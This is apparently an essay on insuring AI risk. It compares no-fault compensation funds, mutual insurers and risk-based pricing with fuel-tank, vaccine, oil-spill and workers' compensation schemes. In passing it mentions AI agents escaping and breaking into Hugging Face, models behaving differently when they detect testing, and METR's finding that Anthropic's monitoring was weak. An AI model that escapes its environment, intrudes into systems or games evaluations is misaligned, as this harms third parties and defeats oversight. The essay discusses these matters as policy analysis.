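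Cyber insurers have nevertheless been profitable. Even in 2017, when two attacks spread around the world, they paid out only about 32 percent of the premiums they collected. An insurer can profit by estimating the average risk correctly and excluding the worst disasters from coverage, without knowing which of its clients are dangerous. An AI insurer's profits would therefore not prove that its clients had become safer.

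Insurers have had more success with simple conditions. Many now refuse to cover a company unless its staff log in with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. This works because the safeguard is well understood and insurers can check that it is in place. Trout suggests that an AI insurer could require protection against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to an AI system in the material it reads.

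A cyber insurer typically gives its client a list of approved lawyers, who hire the technical investigators after an attack. Lawyers do the hiring partly because American courts may treat an investigation as confidential if its purpose is to help a lawyer prepare for a lawsuit. In an earlier study based on more than 60 interviews, Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, and sometimes not to write a report. They also restricted who could see the findings, even within the company.

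Keeping a weakness secret protects the company in court and may save the insurer money, but the people who could fix the weakness may never learn about it, and neither do other companies that share it. A no-fault fund would weaken the motive for secrecy but not remove it while the company still feared regulators, shareholders or victims outside the fund. The fund would therefore have to make a full technical report a condition of cover.

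### A mutual for AI developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, published by Trout, Kvist and Dattani in September 2026, proposes a mutual insurer for the leading AI developers. All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. They argue that courts are slow and poorly equipped to deal with AI, and that most cases end in settlements written by lawyers instead of investigations by experts.

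The mutual would enforce safety standards on its members, send engineers from some members to review incidents at others, and pay for shared safety research. After the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, specialists from Google and Anthropic might have examined how OpenAI's agents got out and told every member how to prevent a repeat. OpenAI's competitors would have had a financial reason to insist on changes, since they would help pay for the damage from the next escape.

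Members of a mutual insurer could have a large financial interest in one another's safety. Suppose five equal members share all losses and one of them causes $500 million of harm. Each member pays $100 million, including the one that caused the harm, which pays much less than it would owe alone. Sharing losses therefore gives each developer a stronger interest in its competitors' safety but a weaker interest in its own, unless the mutual charges riskier members more.

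Trout recommends compulsory catastrophe cover, under which the government would encourage the leading developers to form a mutual that could return any surplus to them. If they failed to agree, the government would make ordinary insurers form a pool like ANI, which would probably charge more than a mutual. Developers could lend engineers to the mutual, as power companies have lent staff to INPO. This would help because almost everyone who understands the most advanced models works for the companies that build them.

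Without such a push, insurers seem to be withdrawing from AI risks when they could be setting standards for them, as Allen (2026) describes in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

**Would competitors cooperate?** Most of the power companies that founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) served separate territories, so they lost little by helping each other. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and may not want a rival's engineers reading their incident logs. Some competitors do cooperate, though. Many of the largest American law firms insure each other through mutuals (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). The same post outlines a related plan to make AI companies share liability for harm that one of them could not pay for, partly so that they would watch each other. However, law firms' mistakes are much better understood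 than those of AI systems, and law firms reveal fewer secrets when they describe their mistakes.

*Investigating an insurance for AI startup* raises the objection that leading developers mostly don't need outside insurance and know more about their risks than an insurer would. If they don't need it, a mutual insurer would probably have to be compulsory. The knowledge gap is a harder problem. Engineers borrowed from the developers would narrow it, but they would expect to return to the companies whose rules they had been enforcing.

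A mutual insurer belongs to the firms it inspects, so those firms would control its safety standards. Trout concedes that under negligence law a monopoly insurer may resist better standards, because courts often judge a firm by what its industry normally does. If a better test becomes normal, a developer that skips it is easier to sue. The mutual would therefore prefer to bring its worst members up to the existing standard without raising it. Under a no-fault fund, it would pay for harm whether or not the developer was at fault, so it would have a reason to raise the standard whenever prevention cost less than the harm.

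No-fault rules would not stop a mutual's members from agreeing to be lenient with each other. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes an industry-funded body under government supervision, similar to the one that oversees American stockbrokers. The body could impose safety requirements before a model's release and pay its staff more than a government agency can. The paper acknowledges that the industry might capture the body, but points out that technology companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying. The government could supervise a mutual in the same way, but it would need its own experts, and Trout accepts that successful private regulation might discourage it from hiring them.

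Several states are considering a different model, in which private certifiers check AI developers. Connecticut's 2026 AI law sets up a pilot with up to five certifiers, whose approval would help a company defend itself in court. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that certifiers would have a reason to be lenient, because developers would usually choose and pay them. The version in AI Frontiers contrasts this with car safety ratings, which insurers fund and want to be accurate because they also pay for crashes. A lenient AI insurer would eventually have to pay claims too, but if serious accidents are rare, it could collect premiums for many years first.

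### Can an outsider measure the risk yet?

An insurer's inspector can help only if they can tell safer developers from more dangerous ones or recognize precautions that work. Brundage (2026) warns that outsiders lack reliable ways to check leading developers' safety and security claims. Underwriters may also be too trusting. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their clients managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing AI agents. The gap is concerning, even though the surveys asked different people different questions.

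Trout and colleagues want insurers to test AI systems directly instead of waiting for claims. Insurers could give a system standard tasks, hire people to attack it, or deliberately disrupt it to see how it responds. They could then use the scores to help set the premium. This should work reasonably well for an agent that issues refunds, because a tester can give it thousands of realistic requests and count the mistakes. It is much harder to test for a disaster that has never happened, especially if a model might behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

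A review published in October 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, gives some idea of what an expert inspector can do now. METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

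If a safety evaluation might have produced the same reassuring result for a more dangerous model, that result is weak evidence of safety. An underwriter could not use it to set a reliable premium, and an insurer that gave a discount for it might reward the wrong developer.

After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An insurer with the same access could require better monitoring and come back to check, even if it could not say how much this reduced the chance of a catastrophe. It could also check who can copy a model's files, whether test computers can reach the internet, and how long the developer keeps its logs. For now, an AI fund's inspectors would probably do more good by enforcing specific precautions like these than by giving each developer an overall safety score.

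Inspectors would also have to return often. If a model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that finding no longer holds once the developer builds a more capable one. A reactor that ANI inspects will work in much the same way next year, but an AI inspector might need to start again with each new model and finish before the developer deployed it.

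## What do no-fault funds outside the workplace show?

The best test of a flat levy comes from leaking fuel tanks at American gas stations. Michigan closed a public fund that charged all tank owners the same fee, and required owners to buy private insurance priced by risk instead. Leaks then fell by over 20 percent more than in two neighboring states that kept their funds. The evidence from car insurance, New Zealand's accident scheme, vaccines and oil spills is weaker, but it helps to show when regulation can replace risk-based pricing as an incentive for safety.

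### Leaking fuel tanks

In 1988 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required owners of underground fuel tanks to show they could pay to clean up a leak and compensate the neighbors. Many of the tanks belonged to small gas stations, and a bad leak could cost more than the business was worth. Private insurance was scarce and expensive, so Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds. An owner typically paid $100 a year per tank, and a gasoline tax of about a cent a gallon supplied most of the money. The fee was the same for a rusting steel tank from the 1960s as for a new double-walled one.

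The funds paid for cleanups and for harm to other people, regardless of fault. Neighbors could still sue, but the funds covered those claims too, so lawsuits gave owners little additional reason to be careful.

By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax, while Michigan stopped taking new claims, and its tank owners had to insure privately from July 1995. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used records of about 236,000 tanks to compare leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003.

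Careful firms may choose different insurers from careless ones, which would make a comparison misleading. This was hardly a problem here, because the public funds were so cheap that nearly every owner used one where it existed, and in Michigan no owner could use one after 1995.

| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Change |
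|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Michigan** | Private, priced by risk | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| **Illinois** | Public, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| **Indiana** | Public, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks fell in all three states because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's. Yin and colleagues calculate that the difference amounted to about 3,200 avoided leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

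Michigan started with more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have ended at 3.50 instead of 2.56. By that comparison, the change prevented about 2,000 leaks, still a 27 percent reduction.

### What the insurers charged for

One large insurer's 2004 premiums ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A station with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks could cut its premium by about $3,300 a year by replacing them. In an example by Yin and colleagues, replacing them a year early costs the owner about $2,700, mainly in interest, so the saving makes early replacement worthwhile. Under a flat fee, the owner would save nothing by replacing the tanks early and would wait.

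Insurers also turned some owners away. In 1997, one refused to cover a typical 1975 system of bare steel tanks with no protection against rust. Two others would insure it for $3,800 and $5,610 a year, compared with $825 to $1,350 for a new fiberglass system.

Michigan's station owners seem to have responded. About half of the state's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open, where the leak rate fell from 8.08 to 3.51 per 100 in Michigan and from 6.27 to 3.72 in Illinois. The other half came from stations that closed. About the same share closed in both states, but those in Michigan had leaked more and closed sooner. At the stations that stayed open, the number of tanks more than 20 years old rose by 31 percent in Illinois and did not change in Michigan.

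This is much stronger evidence for risk rating than for experience rating. A past leak raised the premium by only 10 to 20 percent. For the station with three old tanks, that meant at most about $830 a year, while an average cleanup cost $125,000. The insurers relied mostly on a tank's age and construction, which anyone can check and which engineers know are predictors of leaks. AI insurers have no comparable list of features known to predict harm. A developer is plausibly safer if it keeps its test computers off the internet, but nobody has enough records of such computers to estimate how much lower its premium should be.

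### Other explanations for Michigan's improvement

Some owners may have hidden leaks to keep their premiums from rising. Yin and colleagues doubt that many did, because federal law set a penalty of $11,000 a day for failing to report a leak, states tested the soil when an owner removed a tank, and buyers tested it before they bought a station. But they admit that there are no hard data on unreported leaks.

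There is a little evidence on the other side. *The Report* (2013) of Michigan's Underground Storage Tank System Cleanup Advisory Board reprints an EPA study of tank insurance. In that study, one insurer described owners who tried to clean up a leak themselves until the cost became unmanageable. Many policies excluded leaks that began before a stated date. An owner who discovered an old leak after 1995 might therefore have had no cover for it, which would have given owners less reason to look for leaks.

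Closing the fund could also have distorted the figures. In 1992 Michigan announced that the fund would stop accepting claims in 90 days, but it kept accepting them until 1995. Both deadlines gave owners a reason to find and report old leaks while the state would still pay. A rush in 1992 would have raised the "before" rate. Yin and colleagues leave 1995 out of their averages, but any leaks that owners hurried to report that year would still be missing from the "after" rate. Michigan also rewrote its cleanup law in 1995 and 1996, making owners liable only for contamination they had caused and basing cleanup standards on the risk at each site.

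None of this explains why Michigan's surviving stations got rid of old tanks faster, so some of the improvement was probably real, though its size is less certain. Yin and colleagues wanted other researchers to repeat the test in the nine states that closed their funds after Michigan did.

### Why Michigan went back to a fund

The private policies prevented more leaks than the fund but paid less reliably. Of the 25 policies the EPA examined, 22 excluded losses caused by breaking environmental law. In a 2009 survey of Michigan owners, ten of those who had made a claim said their insurer paid in full, three said it paid part and seven said it paid nothing. Only 62 of 556 owners returned the survey, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The EPA could not determine from its evidence whether the insurance was working.

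The advisory board, most of whose members came from the oil and fuel business, urged Michigan to bring back a public fund, and the state did. According to the State of Michigan's *Submitting an MUSTA cleanup fund claim*, the new fund pays up to $1 million per claim, less a deductible, for leaks that owners discovered and reported on or after December 30, 2014. Michigan had kept the old fuel tax. By the board's account, the tax raised about $850 million after 1995, and tank owners got back about $30 million of it. Legislators spent some of the rest on unrelated work, such as checking that gas pumps measured accurately. Developers asked to pay into an AI fund would want some protection against their money being diverted in this way.

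Public funds remain common. They had paid out roughly $10 billion since 2002, according to the EPA's January 2021 page *State Financial Assurance Funds*. Unlike insurers, they can also clean up leaks from tanks that have no owner able to pay, as GAO, the audit agency of Congress, explains.

A public fund can pay every victim and still charge dangerous owners more, but Yin and colleagues knew of no state fund that charged owners for past leaks. The funds' only threat was to refuse to pay for an owner who broke the technical rules, and an EPA official told the researchers that they did not always carry it out. They were reluctant because owners and legislators regarded the money as an entitlement, and somebody had to clean up the site anyway.

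Government inspectors checked tanks in all three states, and Michigan and Illinois inspected 30 to 40 percent of theirs each year. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that inspections are not enough on their own, because agencies can't monitor every owner and small firms can escape fines by going bankrupt. An insurer can ask every owner about every tank when it renews the policy. The federal rules also gave owners of old tanks ten years to meet the new standard on rust, and insurance prices could encourage them to meet it sooner. In Illinois, many stations stayed open until the deadline and then closed abruptly. Michigan had no similar drop in the number of stations.

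### No-fault car insurance

Sixteen American states adopted no-fault car insurance between 1971 and 1976. It works very differently from a fund financed by those who create the risk. Suppose Ann drives into Bob. In a state that relies on lawsuits, Bob claims from Ann's insurer, which may then raise her premium. In a no-fault state, Bob's own insurer pays for his injuries, and he can usually sue Ann only if the injuries are serious. No-fault insurance therefore shifts much of the cost of Bob's injuries away from the driver who caused them, whereas a fund for AI harms would charge that cost to the developer.

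Researchers have disagreed for more than 40 years about whether no-fault car insurance increases fatal accidents. In 1982 the economist Elisabeth Landes reported that fatal accidents had risen by 2 to 5 percent in states with mild limits on lawsuits, and by as much as 10 to 15 percent in states with the strictest limits. Later work covering 1967 to 1989 found no increase in fatal accident rates in the states that had switched to no-fault.

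Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, in *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance*, examined all the states from 1982 to 1994 and agreed with Landes. Their result depends on statistical adjustments. Before adjustment, the fatal accident rate was about 15 percent lower in no-fault states, according to figures reported by Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. But drivers in the other states sped and drank more. When the researchers adjusted for such differences, and for drivers' ages, rural highways and emergency medical care, they found that no-fault was associated with a higher fatal accident rate. That reversal can happen for good reasons, but it means that a few omitted differences between states could reverse the result again.

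Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities*, followed the states over a longer period, 1970 to 1998, in which many changed their laws. They estimated that no-fault laws raised traffic deaths by about 6 percent. (NBER's summary, *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, gives 10 percent.) They also found more deaths where more drivers had insurance of any kind, which is the moral hazard economists would expect. Drivers who will not have to pay may speed a little more, put off buying a safer car or drive farther.

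RAND's *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (2010) reviewed this literature and found no conclusive effect on accidents. Its clearest finding was that premiums and claim costs grew faster in no-fault states than in other states, mainly because medical costs rose sharply. Supporters had expected no-fault to save money by reducing legal fees. Georgia, Connecticut and Colorado have gone back to lawsuits.

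Even a firm answer would be weak evidence about AI developers, because drivers face different incentives. A driver who causes a crash may die in it, and Cohen and Dehejia raise the possibility that drivers' concern for their own safety is enough to make them careful, regardless of what the law requires them to pay others. Nobody at OpenAI was in physical danger when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Drivers also face the police, and under either system an insurer usually pays most of the bill.

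So even if no-fault has no effect on drivers, developers might still become less careful under a system that charged them less for harm. If it does cause 6 percent more deaths, the effect could well be larger on developers, who risk only other people's lives. In both cases, the cause would be that injurers pay less for harm, not that there is no test for fault. Car no-fault reduces what the injurer pays, but a well-priced fund could increase it.

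### New Zealand

New Zealand has gone furthest in replacing lawsuits. Since April 1974 a public scheme has covered almost every accidental injury, whether it happens at work, on the road, in a hospital or at home. In return, victims cannot sue for compensation. Courts can still award damages meant to punish outrageous conduct, but they rarely do. Employers, workers and vehicle owners fund the scheme through levies, and taxpayers fund cover for people without jobs.

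If lawsuits had been keeping New Zealanders careful, accidents should have increased after the no-fault scheme began in 1974. A 1985 study by the law professor Craig Brown found no such increase on the roads. But the government had lowered the speed limit a few months before the scheme began, because of the oil crisis, and people were driving less. Lawsuits had also cost drivers little before the change, because insurance against injuring others had been compulsory since the late 1920s. Premiums did not depend on a driver's record, and the reform replaced them with another flat charge.

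Hospitals offer a better comparison with AI developers, since a surgeon's mistake hurts someone else. In New Zealand, workers and taxpayers fund compensation for medical injuries, and neither doctors nor hospitals pay a levy based on the injuries they cause. A study of 1998 hospital records, led by Peter Davis, found that about 13 percent of admissions involved an injury from medical care, many of them minor. Similar studies in Australia and Britain, where patients could sue, produced figures in the same range. This suggests that lawsuits were not preventing a large share of medical injuries in those two countries. Charging hospitals the full cost of their errors might still prevent injuries, but the comparison can't test this because none of the three countries did so.

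Employers' levies have always varied by industry, but the rules on adjusting them for each firm's record have changed repeatedly. A 1992 law introduced this adjustment, known as experience rating. Private insurers were allowed to compete for a single year from 1999, after which the scheme returned to a public monopoly with rates set mainly by industry. Experience rating resumed in 2011, under rules that let a small firm's levy rise or fall by only 10 percent. Some large employers pay their own workers' claims in exchange for a much lower levy, so they bear almost the whole cost of an accident.

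The effect of any one of these changes would be hard to isolate, because safety regulation was changing too. In November 2010 an explosion at the Pike River coal mine killed 29 men. A royal commission criticized the government's mine inspectors as well as the company, and in 2013 an official taskforce reported that New Zealanders were dying at work at about twice the Australian rate. No-fault compensation cannot be the whole reason for that gap, because Australian workers have it too. The taskforce put much of the blame on a weak regulator, and the government created a new one that year.

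From 2015 the scheme also tried risk rating, charging car owners according to how well their car model protected people in a crash. The government ended this in 2019, after critics objected that the highest charges fell on people who could not afford a newer car. Charging a risky AI startup more than Google would probably provoke a similar complaint.

### Vaccines

The American vaccine program, which several AI proposals take as a model, has a flat tax and an unusually strong regulator. Congress created it in 1986, after lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine had driven up prices and led manufacturers to leave the market. People who may have been injured by a covered vaccine must apply to the program before suing the manufacturer. They can reject its decision and sue, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they cannot argue that the vaccine's design was defective.

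A manufacturer therefore has little to fear from either the fund or the courts if it fails to design a safer vaccine. Vaccines have nevertheless become safer in some respects. During the 1990s American children switched from the old whooping cough vaccine, which often caused fevers and sometimes seizures, to a purified version with fewer side effects. The tax did not reward the switch, because the rate at the time was $4.56 a dose for both versions. Government scientists had supported research on the new version, regulators approved it, and official recommendations then created a market for it.

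The regulator can also act quickly. In 1999, doctors' reports to a national monitoring system linked a new rotavirus vaccine to a dangerous blockage of the bowel in infants. Health officials suspended the vaccine's use less than a year after its approval, and the manufacturer withdrew it. Raising the manufacturer's premium could not have worked that fast.

This doesn't prove that the regulator fully replaced the incentive Congress removed. Nobody can observe the vaccines that manufacturers would have developed if they had still been exposed to lawsuits. Some vaccines might have been safer, but some manufacturers might have quit. The arrangement depends on a regulator that reviews every product before release, checks manufacturing, and collects reports of harm from people other than the manufacturer. If the regulator became lax, the flat tax would not make up for it.

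### Oil spills

The federal oil spill fund also gets much of its money from a flat tax, which was nine cents a barrel in 2025. A company with leaky tankers pays the same rate as a careful one. Yet the fund does not remove the incentive to prevent spills, because a law Congress passed in 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, makes the company responsible for a spill strictly liable, with the fund as a backstop.

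The company responsible for a spill must pay for the cleanup and the damage, usually up to a limit. The limit does not apply if the company was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule. The fund pays when nobody knows who spilled the oil or when the company cannot or will not pay, and it then tries to recover the money. A ship's owner or operator must show in advance that they could pay up to the limit.

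Spills from tankers fell sharply after 1990. The law that set the liability rules also required new tankers to have double hulls and phased out the old ones, so the decline can't be credited to liability alone. Above the liability limit, the whole industry pays for one company's spill through the tax.

If this design were applied to AI, the amount a developer paid would still depend on the harm it caused, and a small tax on all developers would compensate the victims of those that were untraceable or bankrupt. Most victims would still have a dispute with the developer, but strict liability would make it simpler than a negligence suit.

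### Price or regulation?

| Scheme | Did the payer's bill vary with its safety? | How strong was the regulator? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fuel tanks, public funds** | No | Moderate: inspections, but ten years' grace for old tanks | Leaks fell by about half |
| **Fuel tanks, Michigan after 1995** | Yes, mostly by age and type of tank | The same | Leaks fell by 61 percent |
| **Car no-fault** | Less than under lawsuits | Police and licensing | Disputed, from no effect to as much as 15 percent more fatal accidents under the strictest laws |
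| **New Zealand workplaces** | By industry, and at times by firm | Weak before 2013 | High death rate, cause unclear |
| **Vaccines** | No | Very strong: approval before sale | Safer products in some cases |
| **Oil spills** | Tax no, liability yes | Strong: double hulls required | Far fewer tanker spills |

Price seems to matter most where regulation leaves firms a choice. Tank owners could legally keep rusty tanks until 1998, but a premium led some to get rid of them sooner. Vaccine manufacturers cannot sell a product until the regulator approves it, so a flat tax leaves less room for carelessness. Nuclear power has both inspections and risk-based premiums, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to safety.

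The table doesn't support much more than that. Only the tank study compares places with similar regulators and different prices, and the other schemes differ in too many ways to show the effect of price. For instance, vaccine manufacturers are few and have valuable reputations, while gas stations are numerous and often poor. Either difference might explain why gas stations needed a price as an incentive for safety and vaccine manufacturers did not.

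There are as few leading AI developers as vaccine manufacturers, so a regulator could realistically examine each of their products before release. But in the United States no general law yet requires approval for a new model, so developers are about as free as the owners of old tanks were before 1998. The businesses that deploy AI agents, like gas stations, are too numerous for any agency to watch closely. Basing their premiums on a few checkable precautions, such as requiring a person to approve large payments, could have some of the effect that such pricing had in Michigan.

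## What is lost when victims give up the right to sue?

Workers' compensation pays only about a fifth of what work injuries and illnesses cost in the United States, and workers generally can't sue their employers for the rest. Employers therefore gain less from preventing harm, even if insurers set their premiums accurately. Victims who can't sue also lose a way to find out what a company knew about a danger. But lawsuits often fail to compensate people or expose wrongdoing, and some compensation systems keep part of the right to sue.

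### A fifth of the cost

Leigh and Marcin (2012), in *Workers' compensation benefits and shifting costs for occupational injury and illness*, estimated that workers' compensation paid $51.7 billion in benefits in 2007. Leigh put the full cost of that year's work injuries and illnesses at about $250 billion. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, reported in *Adding Inequality to Injury* (2015) that workers and their families bore 50 percent of the cost, private health insurers 13 percent and government programs 16 percent.

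The share is low partly because many people never claim. OSHA cites studies in which fewer than 40 percent of eligible workers applied for benefits. In California, a third of the workers whose own amputations appeared in their employers' records received no workers' compensation. People who do claim recover only part of their loss. New Mexico workers who received benefits for lost wages were still almost $31,000 poorer over ten years than if they had not been hurt.

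Diseases pull the average down further. Leigh and Robbins (2004) compared medical estimates of deaths from occupational disease with state compensation records and concluded that the programs compensated only about 1 percent of those deaths in 1999. Many of these diseases appear years after the worker has left the job, and doctors rarely connect them to the work. For injuries alone, the employer's share in 2007 was at most 27 percent. AI harms that surface slowly or look like ordinary bad luck would probably resemble diseases more than injuries.

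In the formula for the share of harm a firm pays for, r × c is 21 percent, so a firm would pay only 21 cents for each dollar of harm even if premiums followed its record perfectly. Taking the $3 million precaution would save the developer in the earlier invented example $1.68 million, compared with $2.88 million under lawsuits. The union leader John Mitchell made the underlying argument in 1911, when he said that employers would protect a worker if killing him cost more than protecting him (Linder, *Fatal Subtraction*, 1994).

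Some employers avoid even the 21 cents by hiring temporary workers for dangerous jobs. The staffing agency's insurance covers those workers, so their injuries don't raise the premium of the company that controls the workplace. OSHA cites research from Washington State in which temporary workers in construction and manufacturing had twice the injury rate of other workers. An AI developer could similarly pay a contractor to run its riskiest tests, unless the fund charged the developer for the contractor's accidents.

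OSHA argues that shifting costs this way has "lessened or eliminated" the incentive that experience rating provides. Claims fall when premiums depend on them, so "eliminated" is too strong. The old negligence system paid even less, roughly 3 to 5 percent of the loss when a worker was killed.

### How the price of harm can fall

A jury values each victim's loss separately, so damages tend to rise with wages and medical bills unless a legislature caps them. A fund pays the amount set by statute. The American vaccine program has paid $250,000 for a death since Congress created it in 1986, and inflation has cut that sum's value by about two-thirds.

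State legislatures have also reduced workers' compensation deliberately. Duff (2023) recalls in *Fifty Years After "Inadequate and Inequitable"* that a national commission concluded in 1972 that the system "was neither adequate nor equitable". The commission made 19 essential recommendations, and many states improved their benefits while Congress seemed likely to step in. According to Spieler, the average state followed about seven of the recommendations in 1972 and twelve in 1980. The threat of federal action then faded, employers' costs rose, and between 1989 and 1997 most states passed laws to reduce benefits.

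Many of the cuts were hard to notice because they left the weekly benefit unchanged but restricted who could get it. Several states now pay only if work was the main cause of a disability. A warehouse worker with an old back problem might get nothing if lifting a heavy box leaves them unable to work. Some of these workers could not sue either. Oregon extended employers' immunity to such cases in 1995, and later let workers sue if the state had rejected their claims because work was not the main cause.

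The economist Leslie Boden blames competition between states for cuts to workers' compensation benefits. Each state cuts benefits because it fears that its neighbors are cheaper for business, and the neighbors respond with cuts of their own (quoted in Boston University's *Citing Professor, Labor Department Calls for Change*, 2016). The Labor Department called this a "race to the bottom" in 2016. ProPublica's *U.S. Labor Department* reports that compensation for an amputated arm ranged from $45,000 to $740,000, with large gaps even between neighboring states. The insurance rating organization NCCI accepts that a handful of states may have shifted costs to federal disability insurance but says the facts don't support the idea of a race, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cost Cutting in Workers' Comp Is Morally and Financially Hazardous*.

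Total workers' compensation benefits fell from $1.65 per $100 of payroll in 1990 to $0.91 in 2014. The latest figures from the National Academy of Social Insurance (2026) imply roughly $0.60 in 2023. The academy warns that its data can't show whether benefits are adequate, and safer workplaces account for some of the decline. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *Workers' Compensation System Report* (2026) shows that cash benefits per $100 of payroll in the state fell by 41 percent between 2004 and 2024. That fall came from a drop in claims, as the average cash benefit per claim grew 16 percent faster than wages up to 2023.

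Stricter eligibility rules can also reduce the number of claims. Spieler cites a study by Terry Thomason and John Burton, which found that Oregon's legal changes cut claims by 12 to 28 percent between 1987 and 1996. Xuguang Guo and Burton found that changes in eligibility explained more of the national fall in cash benefits during the 1990s than the fall in injuries did. An AI fund's costs could likewise drop if a legislature narrowed the definition of harm, and developers could then cite their lower premiums as proof that their models had become safer.

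Benefits under an AI fund would be vulnerable to such cuts because a few large developers would have much to gain from lobbying for them, while future victims would not yet know they would be harmed. A national fund would prevent competition between states but not between countries. Congress could link benefits to wages and medical prices, and restore the right to sue if payments fell below a set share of victims' losses. Developers would then risk losing their immunity from lawsuits by lobbying successfully for cuts.

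### What the asbestos lawsuits uncovered

Clarence Borel installed insulation in Texas from 1936 to 1969 and developed two diseases caused by asbestos. Workers' compensation protected his employers from lawsuits, but it did not protect the insulation's manufacturers, so he sued the manufacturers. He died before the trial. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for his widow, ruling that manufacturers must keep up with expert knowledge of their products' dangers and warn the people who use them. Thousands of other workers then sued.

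In 1977 lawyers in a New Jersey case obtained letters kept by Sumner Simpson, who had been president of the asbestos company Raybestos-Manhattan. In 1935 he had written to a lawyer at Johns-Manville, the largest manufacturer, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." Another document showed that in 1949 a Johns-Manville doctor had advised against telling workers about early signs of disease on their X-rays.

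Workers' compensation was unlikely to uncover such documents, because a worker who doesn't have to prove fault has no reason to ask what the employer knew. Jotwell's *Recasting the Workers' Compensation Grand Bargain*, a review of a book by the historian Nate Holdren, gives the example of a worker who receives 400 weeks of compensation for losing both hands and never tells a jury how it happened. The system also didn't produce a reliable count of deaths. According to Linder, the federal government had no comprehensive figure until the early 1990s, decades after the last state adopted workers' compensation.

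Workers who could not sue their employers over asbestos could still sue its manufacturers. If an AI fund protected developers, deployers and their suppliers from lawsuits, victims would have no such third party to sue. Without lawsuits to uncover internal documents, the fund would need its own power to demand them and a duty to publish what it learned.

Lawsuits were slow to reveal the truth about asbestos. In 1933 Johns-Manville settled with 11 sick employees on condition that their lawyer bring no more such cases, and the public didn't learn of the deal for decades. Irving Selikoff's medical studies of insulation workers in the 1960s did more than any trial to establish how dangerous asbestos was. The lawsuits mainly revealed what the companies had known, and by then many of the executives responsible were dead. Johns-Manville went bankrupt in 1982. RAND researchers later estimated that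 victims received only about 42 cents of every dollar that companies and insurers spent on asbestos litigation through 2002.

Secrecy is common even when victims sue. Fewer than 1% of federal civil cases reach trial, and settlements often require confidentiality. In 2019 Reuters examined the largest groups of federal lawsuits over defective products from the previous 20 years and found that judges had sealed evidence about public health or safety in about half of them.

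Lawsuits can reveal evidence that companies have not published. Court filings unsealed in November 2025, in lawsuits by American school districts against Meta, describe a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety. Meta ended the research without publishing the results and says the method was flawed.

Lawyers can obtain only what a company has recorded. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (2026) warns that developers of medical AI can design the records that courts will later use to judge them.

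### Punishment and standards of care

Juries can award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a company's conduct was outrageous. Some states, including California and New York, don't allow insurers to cover these awards, so the company has to pay them itself, which avoids the moral hazard that weakens ordinary liability. But juries awarded punitive damages in only about 5 percent of the American civil trials that plaintiffs won in 2005, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics. In 1998, the economist Kip Viscusi compared states that allow punitive damages with the few that don't and found no sign that the damages made companies safer. Critics doubted that such an effect could have shown up in his data.

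A court decision can also clarify the law for an entire industry. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 decision in which a German court held Google liable for errors in its AI search summaries and rejected the defense that users could check the answers themselves. The decision affects any company in Germany that publishes AI summaries. If a fund had paid the people harmed, Google's premium might have risen, but nobody would have decided whether telling users to check was enough.

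Court decisions on AI harms arrive slowly. Kusterbeck reports that Neel Guha of Stanford and a colleague analyzed 51 malpractice cases in which patients blamed AI or other software for a physical injury, and that most involved defective or malfunctioning software. In March 2026 the head of a large malpractice insurer said there was almost no precedent for holding AI accountable, according to Medical Economics' *'An unstable situation'* (2026). A fund that investigated its claims could publish safety standards sooner than the courts, but it would lack a judge's independence from the companies that finance the fund.

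### The case for a medical AI fund

Some legal theorists think the debate over deterrence misses the purpose of lawsuits. In what is called civil recourse theory, John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky argue that tort law exists to give people who have been wronged a way to hold the wrongdoer to account. On this view, damages replace lost money and also make the defendant answer for what it did to the victim, which a check from a fund does not do. Harvard Law School's *Recognizing Wrongs* summarizes their book on the subject.

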